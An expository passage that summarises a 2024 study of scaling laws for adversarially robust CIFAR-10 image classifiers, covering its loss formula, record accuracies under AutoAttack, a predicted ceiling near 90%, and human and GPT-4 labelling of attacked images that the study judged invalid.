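Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using generators of different quality. For perfect generated images, one of their formulas for the loss under attack is

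L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α, β and E are constants estimated from the training runs. A larger network shrinks the first term, and more images shrink the second. Neither affects E, the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. Images of lower quality raise both B and E.

In most of these runs, the model was trained on each generated image only once, so D measures both the length of training and the number of different images. The measure of quality, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the statistics of generated and real images. It reflects realism as well as variety, so we can't tell from the study which matters more.

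The formulas showed that the previous record holder was too large for its amount of data. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained on more images with the same computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the record holder's 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% with more computation and 300 million different generated images, and that model's clean accuracy was 93.68%. It still led RobustBench in April 2026. When Bunzel used the leaderboard in July, its CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list had no robust model from after 2024.

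The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times more than the record model needed. This is a very long extrapolation that assumes the same training method throughout.

The researchers looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best model to find out why accuracy might level off below 100%. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify these images. Assuming the three people would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

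On the 2,629 images alone, the people were right about 64% of the time. Their accuracy on the unattacked versions was about 25% higher, so they still got at least a tenth of those wrong. The attack therefore accounts for most of their mistakes but not all. Three colleagues are a very small sample, and they knew what the study was about.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images (7.3% of the test set) invalid because too few of the four labellers could confidently recognise the original class. The images were made at the standard budget of 8, which many researchers had assumed was too small to change what an image shows. For 39% of the invalid images, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the model. Without the invalid images, the record model's accuracy would be 79.49%.

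The 90% figure depends on the model that was attacked, so it isn't a fixed human limit. Attacks on more robust models tend to produce images that also fool people, so a better model could lead to more invalid images. The team's preliminary results suggest that attacks during training also create invalid images. If so, searching the ball more thoroughly could produce both more varied examples and more wrong labels.
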